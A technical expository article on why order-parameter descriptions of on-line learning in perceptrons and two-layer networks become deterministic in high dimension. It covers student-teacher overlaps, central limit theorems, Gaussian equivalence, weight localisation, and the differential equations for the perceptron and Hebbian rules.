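# Why order-parameter descriptions of high-dimensional learning become deterministic: self-averaging and the central limit theorem

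## A student network described by a few overlaps

A neural network computes an output from an input and a set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights, one example at a time, to improve the outputs. A network with N inputs has at least N weights, and when N is large and the examples are random, following every weight through training is impractical and, for most purposes, unnecessary. Statistical physicists instead follow a small number of scalar products between weight vectors, which they call order parameters (mathematicians say "summary statistics"). A few of them determine the network's error, and in a large network they move along smooth curves that differential equations predict, even though each example is random.

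The usual explanation for this relies on the central limit theorem and self-averaging. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms approximately follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Self-averaging means that a quantity measured in one large random system is close to its average over all such systems. Mace and Coolen's *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons* compares the individual weights to the positions of the molecules in a bucket of water. In both cases, people want only the few large-scale quantities that an observer would measure, not the full list.

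### Student and teacher

A theory of learning has to specify what there is to learn. The standard approach is to use a network with fixed weights, the teacher, to define the correct output for every input. A second network, the student, is then trained with a rule that may use the teacher's outputs but not its weights. Straat, Abadi and colleagues (2020) note in *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* that the choice of teacher controls how complex the task is, and that a teacher with more internal units than the student can define a rule the student cannot reproduce. They also distinguish this setting, where the teacher's outputs are correct by definition, from "knowledge distillation", an engineering technique in which the teacher is itself a trained network.

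The smallest example is the perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights and an output of +1 or −1. The input is a list of N numbers, ξ = (ξ₁, …, ξ_N). Its components are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one; they could be coin flips with values ±1, or draws from a Gaussian distribution. The student has a weight vector w and the teacher a weight vector B, which has length one throughout. Two scalar products then decide everything:

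h = w·ξ = w₁ξ₁ + … + w_Nξ_N and b = B·ξ.

The local fields of the student and teacher are h and b, respectively. The student outputs the sign of h, the correct output is the sign of b, and the student is wrong when the signs differ.

In on-line learning each example is new: the training rule uses it for one update and then discards it. The update has the form

w → w + (η/N) · f(h, b) · ξ,

where η is the learning rate and the function f depends on the training rule. In the perceptron rule, f is zero when the two signs agree and equals the sign of b when they differ, so the weights change only after a mistake. The Hebbian rule sets f to the sign of b every time. For a student and teacher whose outputs are the fields themselves, gradient descent on the squared error gives f = b − h. The change in w always points along ξ, and its size depends on the N weights only through h. (Some rules also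 let f depend on the length of w, which does no harm.)

### Why two numbers fix the error

Define the overlaps

R = w·B and Q = w·w.

R measures how far the student extends in the teacher's direction, and Q is the student's squared length. For the perceptron, it follows from plane geometry that these two numbers determine the probability of a wrong answer on a new input.

Only the part of ξ that lies in the plane through w and B affects the two fields. In that plane the student's outputs change sign along the line perpendicular to w, and the teacher's along the line perpendicular to B. If θ is the angle between w and B, the two lines also cross at angle θ, and the inputs on which student and teacher disagree fill two opposite wedges of opening θ. Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction in the plane, so the wedges catch a fraction 2θ/2π of them. Since B has length one, the cosine of θ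 is R/√Q, and therefore

error = (1/π) · arccos(R/√Q).

A student with R = 1 and Q = 4 has a ratio R/√Q of 1/2, so the angle is 60 degrees and the student is wrong on one new input in three. Doubling every weight gives R = 2 and Q = 16, which leaves the ratio and the error unchanged.

Kinzel (1997), in *Phase transitions of neural networks*, derives the formula from the same picture. Mace and Coolen derive it differently because their inputs are coin flips, which favour some directions over others. They assume that h and b are jointly Gaussian when N is large and integrate over the region where their signs differ. The formula is therefore exact at any N for Gaussian inputs, but relies on the central limit theorem for other inputs.

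The current error depends only on the angle, but predicting the future error also requires Q. A step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one, so the effect of the next update depends on the vector's length as well as its angle.

Networks with a hidden layer need a few more overlaps. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla studied a student that adds up the outputs of K hidden units, each with its own weight vector, and a teacher of the same type with M units. The order parameters are the scalar products of each student vector with each teacher vector, and of the student vectors with themselves and each other. With three units in each network, there are nine student-teacher products and six student-student products, for a total of 15 whether the student has 300 weights or three million. Saad and Solla give the error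 as an explicit sum of arcsines computed from these numbers.

Conventions differ between papers. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, use weight vectors with length of order √N and divide every overlap by N. Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, do the same and also give the input components variance 1/N. The perceptron's error is the same function of the angle under either convention.

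### The 1/N step and the learning time

The factor 1/N in the update looks like a technicality, but the whole description depends on it. Taking the scalar product of the update with B, and then squaring the updated vector, gives the change that one example makes:

change in R = (η/N) · f · b,

change in Q = (2η/N) · f · h + (η²/N²) · f² · |ξ|².

The fields h and b are of order one, since their variances are Q and 1. The squared length of the input, |ξ|², is a sum of N terms with mean one, so it is close to N and cancels one of the two factors of 1/N in the last term. Every contribution is then of order 1/N. Suppose we apply the perceptron rule with N = 1000 and η = 1 to an example with b = 0.5 and h = −0.3. The signs differ, so f = 1. R rises by 0.0005, and Q rises by (−0.6 + 1)/1000 = 0.0004.

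It takes about N such examples to change the overlaps appreciably, so learning time is measured by α, the number of examples divided by N. One example advances α by 1/N and changes R and Q by amounts of order 1/N, so the ratio of these changes to the change in α stays finite and can become a derivative as N grows. Mace and Coolen scale the weight updates by 1/N for this purpose. Without that factor, and with weights of length about one, a single mistake would add about 1000 to Q in the example above and overwhelm whatever the student had learned before. With a factor of 1/N² instead, N examples would barely change the student. Straat and colleagues justify α more simply, on the grounds that the number of examples should be proportional to the number of weights they have to determine.

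In a high-dimensional space, a new random input is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so most of each step moves w perpendicular to both w and B. When f is of order one, a single such step has a length of order η/√N, which is negligible. But the squared lengths of perpendicular steps add, so N steps contribute a finite amount, of order η², to Q. This contribution is the last term in the change of Q. Through it, the noise that random examples add to the individual weights appears in the deterministic equations as predictable growth in the student's length.

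In the thermodynamic limit, N grows without bound while α, η and the number of hidden units stay fixed. The name comes from the physics of matter, where the number of particles grows at fixed density and fluctuations in quantities such as pressure become negligible. Mace and Coolen show the corresponding effect in simulations of the perceptron rule with random starting weights. When time is measured in units of N examples, the fluctuations in R/√Q shrink as N increases, and its path approaches a smooth curve. They caution that the results might differ for specially constructed teacher vectors.

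Real networks have finitely many inputs, so it matters how large N, the number of inputs, must be for the limit to be a good approximation. Cui and colleagues find that the equations match a single simulated training run at N = 1000. Straat and colleagues report excellent agreement at N = 100 for a related classifier, but their simulation curves are averaged over runs. This is a weaker test because averaging hides the scatter between runs.

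### From disordered materials to on-line learning

The approach grew out of the theory of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the forces between atoms are random but frozen in place. Two samples of such a material differ in their microscopic details but have the same bulk properties. Kinzel traces the history from the spin-glass theories of 1975 to John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory, which Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky solved in 1985 with a few order parameters, and then to Elizabeth Gardner's 1988 work on learning from examples. The review *Neural networks* (2023) explains that in neural networks the data take the place of the frozen disorder.

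On-line learning is easier to analyze than most of these problems because the current weights were trained without the next example and so are independent of it. Reents and Urbanczik (1998), in *Self-averaging and On-line Learning*, credit the idea to Shun-ichi Amari in 1967 and to Kinzel and Ruján in 1990. The 1990 paper studied a perceptron that selects training inputs perpendicular to its current weights, where its output is least certain. Biehl and Schwarze then treated gradient descent in two-layer networks, and in 1995 Saad and Solla extended the analysis to any fixed number of hidden units. The method is still in use. Cui and colleagues apply it to the question of which examples are worth paying an expert to label, and *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) applies it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

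### Three claims

The step from random updates to deterministic equations combines three claims.

1. Gaussian fields: for large N, the fields h and b of a new input are jointly Gaussian.
2. Closure: the average change of the order parameters, taken over the next input, depends only on the order parameters themselves.
3. Vanishing fluctuations: in a large network the order parameters of a single training run stay close to their average over all runs.

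In the standard derivation, the second claim follows from the first. If the input components are independent with unit variance, then h has variance Q, b has variance 1, and their covariance is R, for any N and any weights. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero has no other parameters, so the average of any function of h and b depends only on R and Q. The third claim needs a separate argument, which was missing for years. Mace and Coolen derive their closed equations and then remark that the fluctuations have "apparently" vanished. Reents and Urbanczik noted in 1998 that self-averaging was easy to see in simulations but still lacked a rigorous proof.

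Each claim can hold or fail without the others. Mace and Coolen give a simple example where the first fails. If the inputs are coin flips and the whole weight vector sits on one coordinate, the field takes only two values, however large N is. Closure can still hold in this case. For the rule f = b − h with coin-flip inputs, |ξ|² is exactly N, and the average changes are (η/N)(1 − R) for R and (η/N)[2(R − Q) + η(1 − 2R + Q)] for Q. These expressions depend only on variances and covariances, not on the shape of the distribution. Closure can also fail when the fields are exactly Gaussian. If the inputs are Gaussian but their components are correlated, with covariance matrix C, the variance of h is w·Cw rather than Q, so two students with the same R and Q can have different average updates.

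Reents and Urbanczik built an example in which only the third claim fails. It has no teacher. A vector takes random Gaussian steps whose size is proportional to Q − 1, and the average change of Q is (Q − 1)²/N, a function of Q alone. Nearly every run that starts from Q = 0 follows the deterministic curve. Very rarely, though, the first step is enormous, and Q then grows so fast that these few runs drive the average over all runs to infinity as N increases.

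When training reuses a limited set of examples, the weights come to depend on the particular examples in the set, and the simple derivation of closed equations for R and Q no longer applies. Even so, Mace and Coolen report that the large-scale quantities often depend only on the size of the training set, not on which examples it contains. *On-Line Learning with Restricted Training Sets* assumes the same reproducibility, which simulations support, and averages over both the choice of training set and the order in which the rule draws examples from it.

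## Why projections of a high-dimensional input become jointly Gaussian

A student with K weight vectors w₁, …, w_K and a teacher with M vectors B₁, …, B_M turn each new input ξ into K + M local fields, h_i = w_i·ξ and b_m = B_m·ξ. As in the case of one student and one teacher vector, independent input components with unit variance make the covariances of the fields equal to the overlaps:

average of h_i h_k = w_i·w_k = Q_ik,

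average of h_i b_m = w_i·B_m = R_im,

average of b_m b_n = B_m·B_n = T_mn.

The teacher overlaps T_mn stay constant during training because the teacher does not change. Straat and colleagues give the corresponding result for clustered inputs. If a cluster has its centre at λB_m and variance v in every direction, the student fields for inputs in that cluster have means λR_im and covariances vQ_ik, so the order parameters still determine both, given λ and v.

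Means and covariances alone do not determine the shape of a distribution. If the inputs are Gaussian, the fields are jointly Gaussian at every N without any limit theorem, because any weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is Gaussian. Reents and Urbanczik assume normally distributed components in their perceptron example. Straat and colleagues invoke the central limit theorem at this step, although their inputs are also Gaussian.

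### What the argument assumes

For non-Gaussian inputs, the argument has four premises.

1. The new input is independent of the current weights.
2. The components of the input are independent of one another and have enough finite moments (the k-th moment is the average of the k-th power).
3. No single coordinate carries a substantial share of the length of any weight vector.
4. The number of weight vectors stays fixed as N grows.

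On-line learning guarantees the first premise, as *Ensemble learning of linear perceptron; Online learning theory* points out, because the rule never reuses an input. The current weights can therefore be treated as constants when the next input arrives, and h is a sum of independent random terms w_jξ_j.

This premise matters even though each update is small. An update (η/N)·f·ξ moves w by only about η/√N, but it moves w along ξ, so the field of that input changes by (η/N)·f·|ξ|², or about ηf. In the perceptron example with η = 1 and h = −0.3, a single update raises the input's field to about 0.7. Inputs already used in training therefore have different fields from new ones, and *Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets I* reports non-Gaussian student fields when examples repeat.

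The fourth premise lets us extend a result about one field to all the fields jointly. Several random numbers are jointly Gaussian exactly when every weighted sum of them is Gaussian. A weighted sum of the fields, such as 2h₁ − 3b₁, is the projection of ξ onto a single vector, here 2w₁ − 3B₁. So it is enough to study one projection u·ξ, provided that u is spread over many coordinates. A fixed number of spread-out vectors can only combine into vectors that are spread out or short. This fails with N weight vectors, because N perpendicular vectors whose entries all equal ±1/√N can add up to a vector with a single non-zero coordinate.

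### How far a field is from Gaussian

Let u have length one. The terms u_jξ_j in its field are independent but differ in size, so the simplest central limit theorem, for identically distributed terms, does not apply. Lyapunov's version does. It requires the sum of the terms' third absolute moments to become negligible compared with the cube of the standard deviation of the whole sum:

Σ_j E|u_jξ_j|³ / (Σ_j u_j²)^(3/2) → 0 as N grows,

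where E denotes an average over inputs. For a unit vector and identically distributed components, the left side is E|ξ₁|³ times the sum of cubed weights, Σ_j |u_j|³. That sum is never larger than the largest |u_j| and never smaller than its cube, so it is small exactly when every coordinate is small. It equals 1/√N when all weights have the same size and 1 when a single coordinate carries the whole vector.

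The sum of cubed weights also controls the error at finite N. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the bound with a replacement method that goes back to Lindeberg. Take a smooth function F of the fields and replace the components of the input by Gaussian ones, one at a time. To see what replacing component j does to the average of F, expand F around the fields without that component:

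- The terms without component j are the same before and after the replacement.
- The terms linear and quadratic in component j have equal averages, because the old and the new component both have mean zero and variance one and are independent of the rest of the input.
- The cubic terms may differ. Their size is at most |u_j|³ times a constant.

Adding up the N replacements gives

|E F(original fields) − E F(Gaussian fields)| ≤ C · Σ_j |u_j|³,

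where, with several weight vectors, the vector with the largest sum counts. The constant C depends on the number and lengths of the vectors, on the moments of the inputs, and on how fast F and its first three derivatives grow, but not on N. With equal weights each replacement costs about N^(−3/2), so N of them cost about 1/√N. This is 0.1 for a hundred inputs and 0.01 for ten thousand, in both cases times C.

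### Inputs of ±1

For coin-flip inputs, we can compute the deviation from a Gaussian exactly, using the excess kurtosis as a convenient measure. This is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for heavier tails and negative for lighter tails.

Let w have length one, so that h has variance one. In the average of h⁴, only two kinds of product survive: those with one component to the fourth power, and those with two different components squared. There are three ways to pair up four factors, so

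E h⁴ = E[ξ₁⁴] · Σ_i w_i⁴ + 3 · Σ_{i≠j} w_i²w_j².

The second sum equals 1 − Σ_i w_i⁴ because the squared weights sum to one. The excess kurtosis of h is therefore (E[ξ₁⁴] − 3) · Σ_i w_i⁴. If the components are ±1, their fourth moment is 1, so the excess kurtosis is −2 · Σ_i w_i⁴.

| Weight vector (length one) | Σ w_i⁴ | Excess kurtosis of h |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equal weights | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 100 random Gaussian weights, rescaled | about 0.03 | about −0.06 |
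| Half the squared length on one coordinate, the rest spread over very many | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| A single non-zero weight | 1 | −2 |

In the first two rows, the deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the third, it stays at −0.5 however many inputs the network has. The field there is the sum of ±0.71 from the one large weight and a Gaussian from all the others, and its distribution has a flat top instead of a peak.

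With equal weights, the excess kurtosis of h shrinks like 1/N for any distribution of the components with a finite fourth moment. For ±1 inputs the third moment also vanishes by symmetry, so the averages of smooth functions of h approach their Gaussian values faster than the 1/√N bound guarantees. For functions with jumps, such as the sign of h, the error shrinks only like 1/√N, even for symmetric inputs. With 100 equal weights, for example, h can take only the values −10, −9.8, …, 10, and it is exactly zero for 8 percent of inputs, which leaves its sign undefined.

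### Training from spread-out weights

The error bound applies to a given set of weights. Differential equations for a whole training run are justified only if the weights stay spread out as they change, and the traditional derivation does not include a proof of this. Gheissari and Jagannath proved in December 2025 that the weights do stay spread out for a broad class of problems.

The analysis covers on-line gradient descent with step size η/N, on a loss that depends on the input only through its projections onto a fixed number of vectors. A fixed number of second-layer weights may also be trained. Each input is one of a few class centres plus noise, whose components are drawn independently from one distribution with mean zero and variance one. This setting includes student–teacher networks of fixed width and classifiers with one or two layers trained on cross-entropy, the standard classification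 loss, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class.

Their condition on the weights is that every coordinate satisfies

|w_i| ≤ N^(−1/2+ζ), with ζ below 1/8.

The teacher vectors and class centres must also satisfy this condition. For N = 10,000, a unit vector spread equally over all coordinates has entries of size 0.01, and the condition with ζ just under 1/8 allows entries up to about 0.03. A unit vector that meets it must therefore have at least 1,000 nonzero coordinates out of 10,000. Random starting weights with variance 1/N meet the condition with probability approaching one as N grows.

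The number of finite moments the noise needs depends on the loss. If the derivatives of the loss grow no faster than the q-th power of the fields, the theorem requires 20q + 4 or q² + 4 finite moments, whichever is larger. For cross-entropy in a single-layer classifier, q is 1, so the noise needs 24 finite moments. Bounded inputs, such as pixel values, have finite moments of every order and so meet the requirement, which excludes only heavy-tailed noise. Gheissari and Jagannath did not try to find the smallest sufficient number.

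Under these conditions, the order parameters follow the same limiting differential equations for every noise distribution as for Gaussian noise. This universality comes from high dimension. In the classical theory of stochastic gradient descent, N stays fixed while the step size shrinks, and the weights follow the gradient of the average loss. The average loss, and therefore the path of the weights, can depend on high moments of the inputs. In high dimension, the average loss still depends on these moments where the weights are concentrated on a few coordinates, but a run that starts from spread-out weights stays away from such configurations.

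To see why, follow one coordinate w_i. Each example changes it by (η/N)·f·ξ_i, which has a random part and an average part.

The random parts are of order η/N and have no preferred sign. After αN examples they add up to about η√α/√N, which is the typical size of a coordinate in a spread-out vector.

The average part is η/N times the average of f·ξ_i. For centred Gaussian inputs, integration by parts turns this average into a weighted sum of the i-th coordinates of the student and teacher vectors, with the same weights for every i. The average change is therefore small when these coordinates are small, and over a learning time α the coordinates grow by at most a factor of the form e^(Cα), where C does not depend on N. For other inputs, the average differs from the Gaussian one by order N^(−1+4ζ), which is smaller than 1/√N when ζ < 1/8.

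This controls a typical coordinate, but one large coordinate among the N is enough to violate the condition. Gheissari and Jagannath therefore bound the tenth moment of the accumulated random part. The probability that a given coordinate exceeds N^(−1/2+ζ) is then roughly N^(−10ζ), and the probability that any of the N coordinates does is at most about N^(1−10ζ). This vanishes as N grows if ζ is above 1/10. With ζ = 1/8, a run that initially satisfies the condition keeps all its coordinates below N^(−1/2+1/8), with probability approaching one, up to a learning time proportional to log N. For large enough N, this includes any fixed learning time α.

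The result about spread-out weights holds only while the weights' lengths stay bounded, and for some losses they could grow without bound. The theorem also requires a smooth loss. This excludes the perceptron rule, which has jumps, and networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), whose output is zero for negative fields and equal to the field for positive ones. A smoothed version of the ReLU is covered. The proof requires independent noise components. The theorem covers only the limiting curves, so small fluctuations around a fixed point can still depend on the input distribution.

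### Starting on one coordinate

Gheissari and Jagannath also show that the condition on the starting weights is necessary. They use phase retrieval, the task of recovering a vector from the squares of its projections, as when a detector records the intensity of a wave but not its phase. The loss on one example is (h² − b²)². All coordinates of the teacher equal 1/√N, and the student starts at w = (1, 0, …, 0). The order parameters therefore start at Q = 1 and R = 1/√N, and R tends to zero as N grows.

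The gradient changes the squared length of w at an average rate proportional to E[h⁴ − h²b²]. At this starting point h is just the first component of the input. The average of h⁴ is therefore the fourth moment of a single component, E[x⁴], and the average of h²b² tends to 1. This makes the initial drift proportional to

E[x⁴] − 1,

which is 2 for Gaussian inputs and 0 for ±1 inputs. (The gradient step goes downhill, so a positive value means that w shrinks.) With ±1 inputs h² equals 1 on every example, and on average the gradient has no effect on the length. A spread-out student with the same Q and R would have a drift of 2 for both kinds of input. In general, for a unit vector w nearly perpendicular to this teacher, the ±1 value is 2 − 2·Σ_i w_i⁴. The drift depends on the same sum of fourth powers as the kurtosis, and Q and R do not determine that sum.

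The squared step also contributes to the change in Q, so the complete rates depend on η. For this loss f = −4(h² − b²)h, and working out the averages at the starting point gives

dQ/dα = −16η + 192η² for Gaussian inputs,

dQ/dα = 32η² for ±1 inputs.

With η = 0.05, the squared length initially falls at a rate of 0.32 in the Gaussian case and rises at a rate of 0.08 in the ±1 case. The two rates are equal only at η = 0.1. Gheissari and Jagannath's result, which holds for any input distribution with all moments finite and a fourth moment other than 3, allows for one exceptional step size because of this kind of cancellation.

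Random initialisation avoids this problem on the student's side. A teacher concentrated on one coordinate is harder to rule out, because real rules often depend on only a few of the inputs. Mace and Coolen's caution about specially constructed teacher vectors applies here, and the effect can be large under the Hebbian rule. With ±1 inputs, a teacher B = (1, 0, …, 0) and a student that starts from zero, the teacher's field is b = ξ₁. Every update then adds exactly η/N to w₁, so w₁ = ηα. The other coordinates collect only noise, with a total squared length close to η²α.

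At α = 1 the student's field is ηξ₁ plus an approximately Gaussian term with standard deviation η. The student is wrong when the second term is larger in magnitude than the first and has the opposite sign, which happens for 16 percent of inputs. Gaussian inputs give R = η√(2/π) and Q = η²(1 + 2/π) at the same learning time, and the arccosine formula then gives an error of 29 percent. The Gaussian theory therefore overestimates the error by almost a factor of two, and adding more inputs does not correct this.

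### The Gaussian equivalence conjecture

The theorem answers part of a question that physicists had raised for more realistic data. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019) introduced the hidden manifold model, which draws D independent Gaussian numbers, with D proportional to N, and passes them through a layer of fixed weights and a nonlinear function to obtain the N inputs. These inputs are neither Gaussian nor independent, but the fields still become Gaussian in the limit, under conditions that the paper formulates as a "Gaussian Equivalence Property".

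In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to generators with many layers, including networks that produce realistic images. They conjectured that if the teacher's weights are independent random draws and the inputs are only weakly correlated in a suitable sense, the fields of student and teacher still approach a joint Gaussian distribution after on-line gradient descent. A second form of the conjecture concerns weights that minimise the error on a fixed training set.

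Goldt and colleagues' proof covers generators with one layer. For any given student whose weights are all of order 1/√N, their theorem bounds the distance between the true distribution of the fields and a Gaussian with the same means and covariances. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the bound reduces to a version of the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds the error in the central limit theorem. If the inputs are correlated, the weight vectors must also avoid certain directions along which the dependence between inputs adds up.

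The theorem applies to weights that meet the conditions, but it does not establish whether training preserves those conditions. Goldt and colleagues had no proof for deep generators and relied on simulations, which agreed with their equations.

Gheissari and Jagannath prove the missing step for on-line learning, but only for inputs that are class centres plus independent noise. They show that the fields of a trained student approach the distribution they would have if the noise were Gaussian, for learning times up to a multiple of log N and while the weights stay bounded. Their phase-retrieval example also shows that the conjecture of Goldt and colleagues is false as stated, because it puts a condition on the teacher's weights but none on the student's starting weights. The on-line form of the conjecture remains unproved for the generated inputs that motivated it, because those inputs have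 dependent coordinates.

### Weights that localise during training

When input coordinates are dependent, training can concentrate weights that were initially spread over the whole input. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained two-layer networks to distinguish two classes of artificial images. To make each image, they drew Gaussian pixel values with neighbours correlated, multiplied them by a gain factor, and passed them through a function that saturates for large values. A high gain pushes most pixels towards two values, which gives the image sharp edges. The two classes differed only in the distance over which pixels were correlated.

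A network with 100 hidden units, trained online on images of 28 by 28 pixels, classified more than 98 percent of inputs correctly. About half of its hidden units developed weights concentrated in a small patch of the image, and the rest developed oscillating patterns across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured the concentration with the inverse participation ratio, Σw_i⁴/(Σw_i²)². For a weight vector of length one, this ratio equals Σw_i⁴, which sets the kurtosis of the projection when the input components are independent.

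As a control, they trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariances. Its accuracy was slightly lower, the ratio stayed near zero, and no unit localised. The covariances therefore cannot explain the effect.

A second experiment shows that the Gaussian theory fails around the time localisation begins. Ingrosso and Goldt trained networks with 8 hidden units and 400 inputs arranged on a line, and averaged the results over twenty runs. They computed the error that the network would have if its fields were Gaussian with the correct covariances. This prediction matched the actual error only until a learning time of about 100. Around the same time, the inverse participation ratio rose and the excess kurtosis of the fields, which had been close to zero, became negative. Before that point, networks trained on the original inputs and on the Gaussian controls had the same error.

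Gheissari and Jagannath's theorem does not apply here because neighbouring inputs are correlated. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, explain how the localisation starts for a single ReLU unit on the same kind of task. They hold one input coordinate fixed and apply the central limit theorem to the rest of the sum. This requires Lindeberg's condition, which is closely related to Lyapunov's and ensures that no single term dominates. They obtain an equation for the weights early in training in which a term φ(a_i) drives coordinate i, where a_i is the correlation between input i and the unit's receptive field. The function φ depends on the distribution of a single input.

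For Gaussian inputs of variance one, φ is a straight line, φ(a) = √(2/π)·a. For ±1 inputs it bends upwards, so the push is about 6 percent above the line at a correlation of 0.4 and about 28 percent above it at 0.8. Coordinates that already correlate strongly with the field therefore get a disproportionately large push, and the weights around them grow into a peak. A second term in the equation limits the overall size of the weights and depends only on the covariances.

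The same equation suggests why the effect is larger for correlated inputs. With N independent inputs and spread-out weights, each correlation a_i is of order 1/√N, where φ is nearly straight. If inputs are correlated over a distance L, each a_i is of order √(L/N). For 400 inputs, the correlation is 0.05 if they are independent and 0.2 if L = 16, the longer of the two distances in Ingrosso and Goldt's second experiment. This raises the advantage of the leading coordinates over the straight line from 0.1 percent to about 1.3 percent, which can matter over a long run. If L grows in proportion to N, the advantage does not disappear in the limit of large N.

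The sign of the excess kurtosis of a single input determines whether a peak forms. In simulations with 30 random starts for each setting, Lufkin and colleagues found inverse participation ratios close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative, as it is for ±1 inputs, and close to zero when it was positive. Their equation is no longer justified once a peak has formed, because a few terms then dominate the sum, but it still predicts the peak's position. For one type of ±1 input, the predicted and simulated positions matched exactly in 26 of 28 runs.

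Spreading the weights over many inputs is not enough to make the field Gaussian when a common random factor scales all the inputs together. Lufkin and colleagues also trained the unit on elliptical distributions, which have this property. In one example with 40 inputs, the tails were so heavy that the kurtosis of the field was infinite. The weights settled into a sine wave across all the inputs, as their theory predicts, but the field was still far from Gaussian. No coordinate dominated the sum, but the common factor multiplies the whole sum, so adding more inputs does not average it out.

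## How the average update closes on the order parameters

The overlaps determine the joint Gaussian distribution of the fields, so they also determine the average effect of the next update. Calculating that average gives the differential equations for the overlaps.

### Averaging over the next input

One example changes R by (η/N)·f·b and Q by (2η/N)·f·h + (η²/N²)·f²·|ξ|², exactly and for any N. When we average these changes over ξ with w held fixed, only |ξ|² needs separate treatment, because everything else depends on the fields alone. For inputs with ±1 components, |ξ|² equals N. For Gaussian inputs, we can split ξ into its part in the plane of w and B, which determines h and b, and the remaining part, which is independent of both. The squared length of the remaining part averages N − 2, and the part in the plane adds a term of order one. The average of f²|ξ|² is therefore N·E[f²] plus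 a correction that does not grow with N.

For large N, the average rates of change are then

dR/dα = η E[f b],

dQ/dα = 2η E[f h] + η² E[f²].

Writing these rates as derivatives already assumes that the random overlaps stay close to their averages.

### The perceptron rule

Reents and Urbanczik write the perceptron rule as f = (sign b − sign h)/2, which makes the averages easy to compute. Let x = h/√Q, which has variance one, and let ρ = R/√Q be the correlation between x and b.

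- **E[f b]** is half of E|b| − E[b·sign x]. The average size of a standard Gaussian number is √(2/π). Since b equals ρx plus a part independent of x, the average of b·sign x is ρ√(2/π). The result is (1 − ρ)/√(2π).
- **E[f h]** follows in the same way with the roles of the fields exchanged. It is −√Q(1 − ρ)/√(2π), or (R − √Q)/√(2π).
- **E[f²]** is the probability of a mistake, arccos(ρ)/π, because f² is one after a mistake and zero otherwise.

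Inserting these gives

dR/dα = η (1 − R/√Q)/√(2π),

dQ/dα = 2η (R − √Q)/√(2π) + η² arccos(R/√Q)/π.

Only R and Q appear on the right, so the equations are closed. (In the step-by-step version that Reents and Urbanczik print, the η² term lacks a factor 1/N. Their differential equations are correct.)

Take η = 1 and a student of length one perpendicular to the teacher, so R = 0 and Q = 1. The student is wrong half the time. R rises at a rate of 0.399, and Q changes at a rate of −0.798 + 0.5 = −0.298. In a network with 1000 inputs, 100 examples advance α by 0.1 and bring R to about 0.040 and Q to about 0.970. There the rates are 0.383 and −0.267, so another 100 examples give R ≈ 0.078 and Q ≈ 0.944. Continuing with a more accurate numerical method gives these values:

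| α | R | Q | R/√Q | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.824 | 0.357 | 38.4% |
| 2 | 0.529 | 0.795 | 0.594 | 29.8% |
| 3 | 0.662 | 0.824 | 0.729 | 24.0% |
| 4 | 0.753 | 0.875 | 0.805 | 20.2% |

Mace and Coolen ran simulations from the same start with 1000 inputs of ±1, and the measured errors lay on the theoretical curve.

Q first falls and then rises because each correction after a mistake has two opposing effects on the length of w. The correction always opposes the student's own field on that input, which shortens w, but it also adds a random component perpendicular to w, which lengthens it. From about α = 1.9 onwards the lengthening is larger, and Q grows without bound. Mace and Coolen find that the error eventually falls as 0.28·α^(−1/3), so reducing it by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many examples.

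### What the η² term does

The perceptron rule follows the gradient of a loss that equals |h| after a mistake and zero otherwise. Averaged over inputs, this loss is (√Q − R)/√(2π). If w moves continuously down the gradient of this average loss, with ηα as the time, R and Q follow exactly the equations above without the η² term.

In the gradient flow, which omits the η² term, √Q falls as fast as R rises, so their sum stays constant. From R = 0 and Q = 1, the student shrinks and turns until R = √Q = 1/2. It then points exactly along the teacher, and the error approaches zero exponentially. With the η² term, the error falls only as a power of α, and the student grows longer instead of settling at length 1/2.

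The η² term can even make a good student worse, whereas under the gradient flow the angle to the teacher can only shrink. Mace and Coolen also started their simulations with an error of about 2.5 percent and Q = 1, and the perceptron rule's error initially increased. In the equations, the gradient part lowers the error there at a rate of 0.010 per unit of α, while the η² term raises it at a rate of 0.051. A student with the same angle and a length above about 5.1 would improve from the start, because the same random step turns a longer vector less.

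For the Hebbian rule, which sets f to sign b on every example, the η² term causes the entire error. The averages are E[f b] = √(2/π), E[f h] = R√(2/π) and E[f²] = 1. A student that starts from zero therefore has

R = η√(2/π)·α and Q = R² + η²α.

Q exceeds R² by η²α, the squared length of the noise that the examples add to the student perpendicular to the teacher. Without this term, the student would always be parallel to the teacher. The term grows more slowly than R², so the error falls approximately as 1/√(2πα).

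For these two rules, only the ratio of η to the student's length matters. Dividing all weights by η removes it from the equations, since f depends only on signs. The growing length therefore acts like a shrinking learning rate, so the error still reaches zero when η is constant. Mace and Coolen instead choose η in proportion to √Q, which gives an equation for the error of the perceptron rule that doesn't involve Q. With η = 2√(2π)·√Q/α at late times, the error falls as 4/(πα), compared with α^(−1/3) for constant η.

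When the corrections scale with the fields, the η² term limits the learning rate instead. The simplest example is the linear rule f = b − h, with the error ε = (1 − 2R + Q)/2, half the mean squared difference between the outputs. Here E[f²] = 2ε, and combining the equations for R and Q gives

dε/dα = −η(2 − η)·ε.

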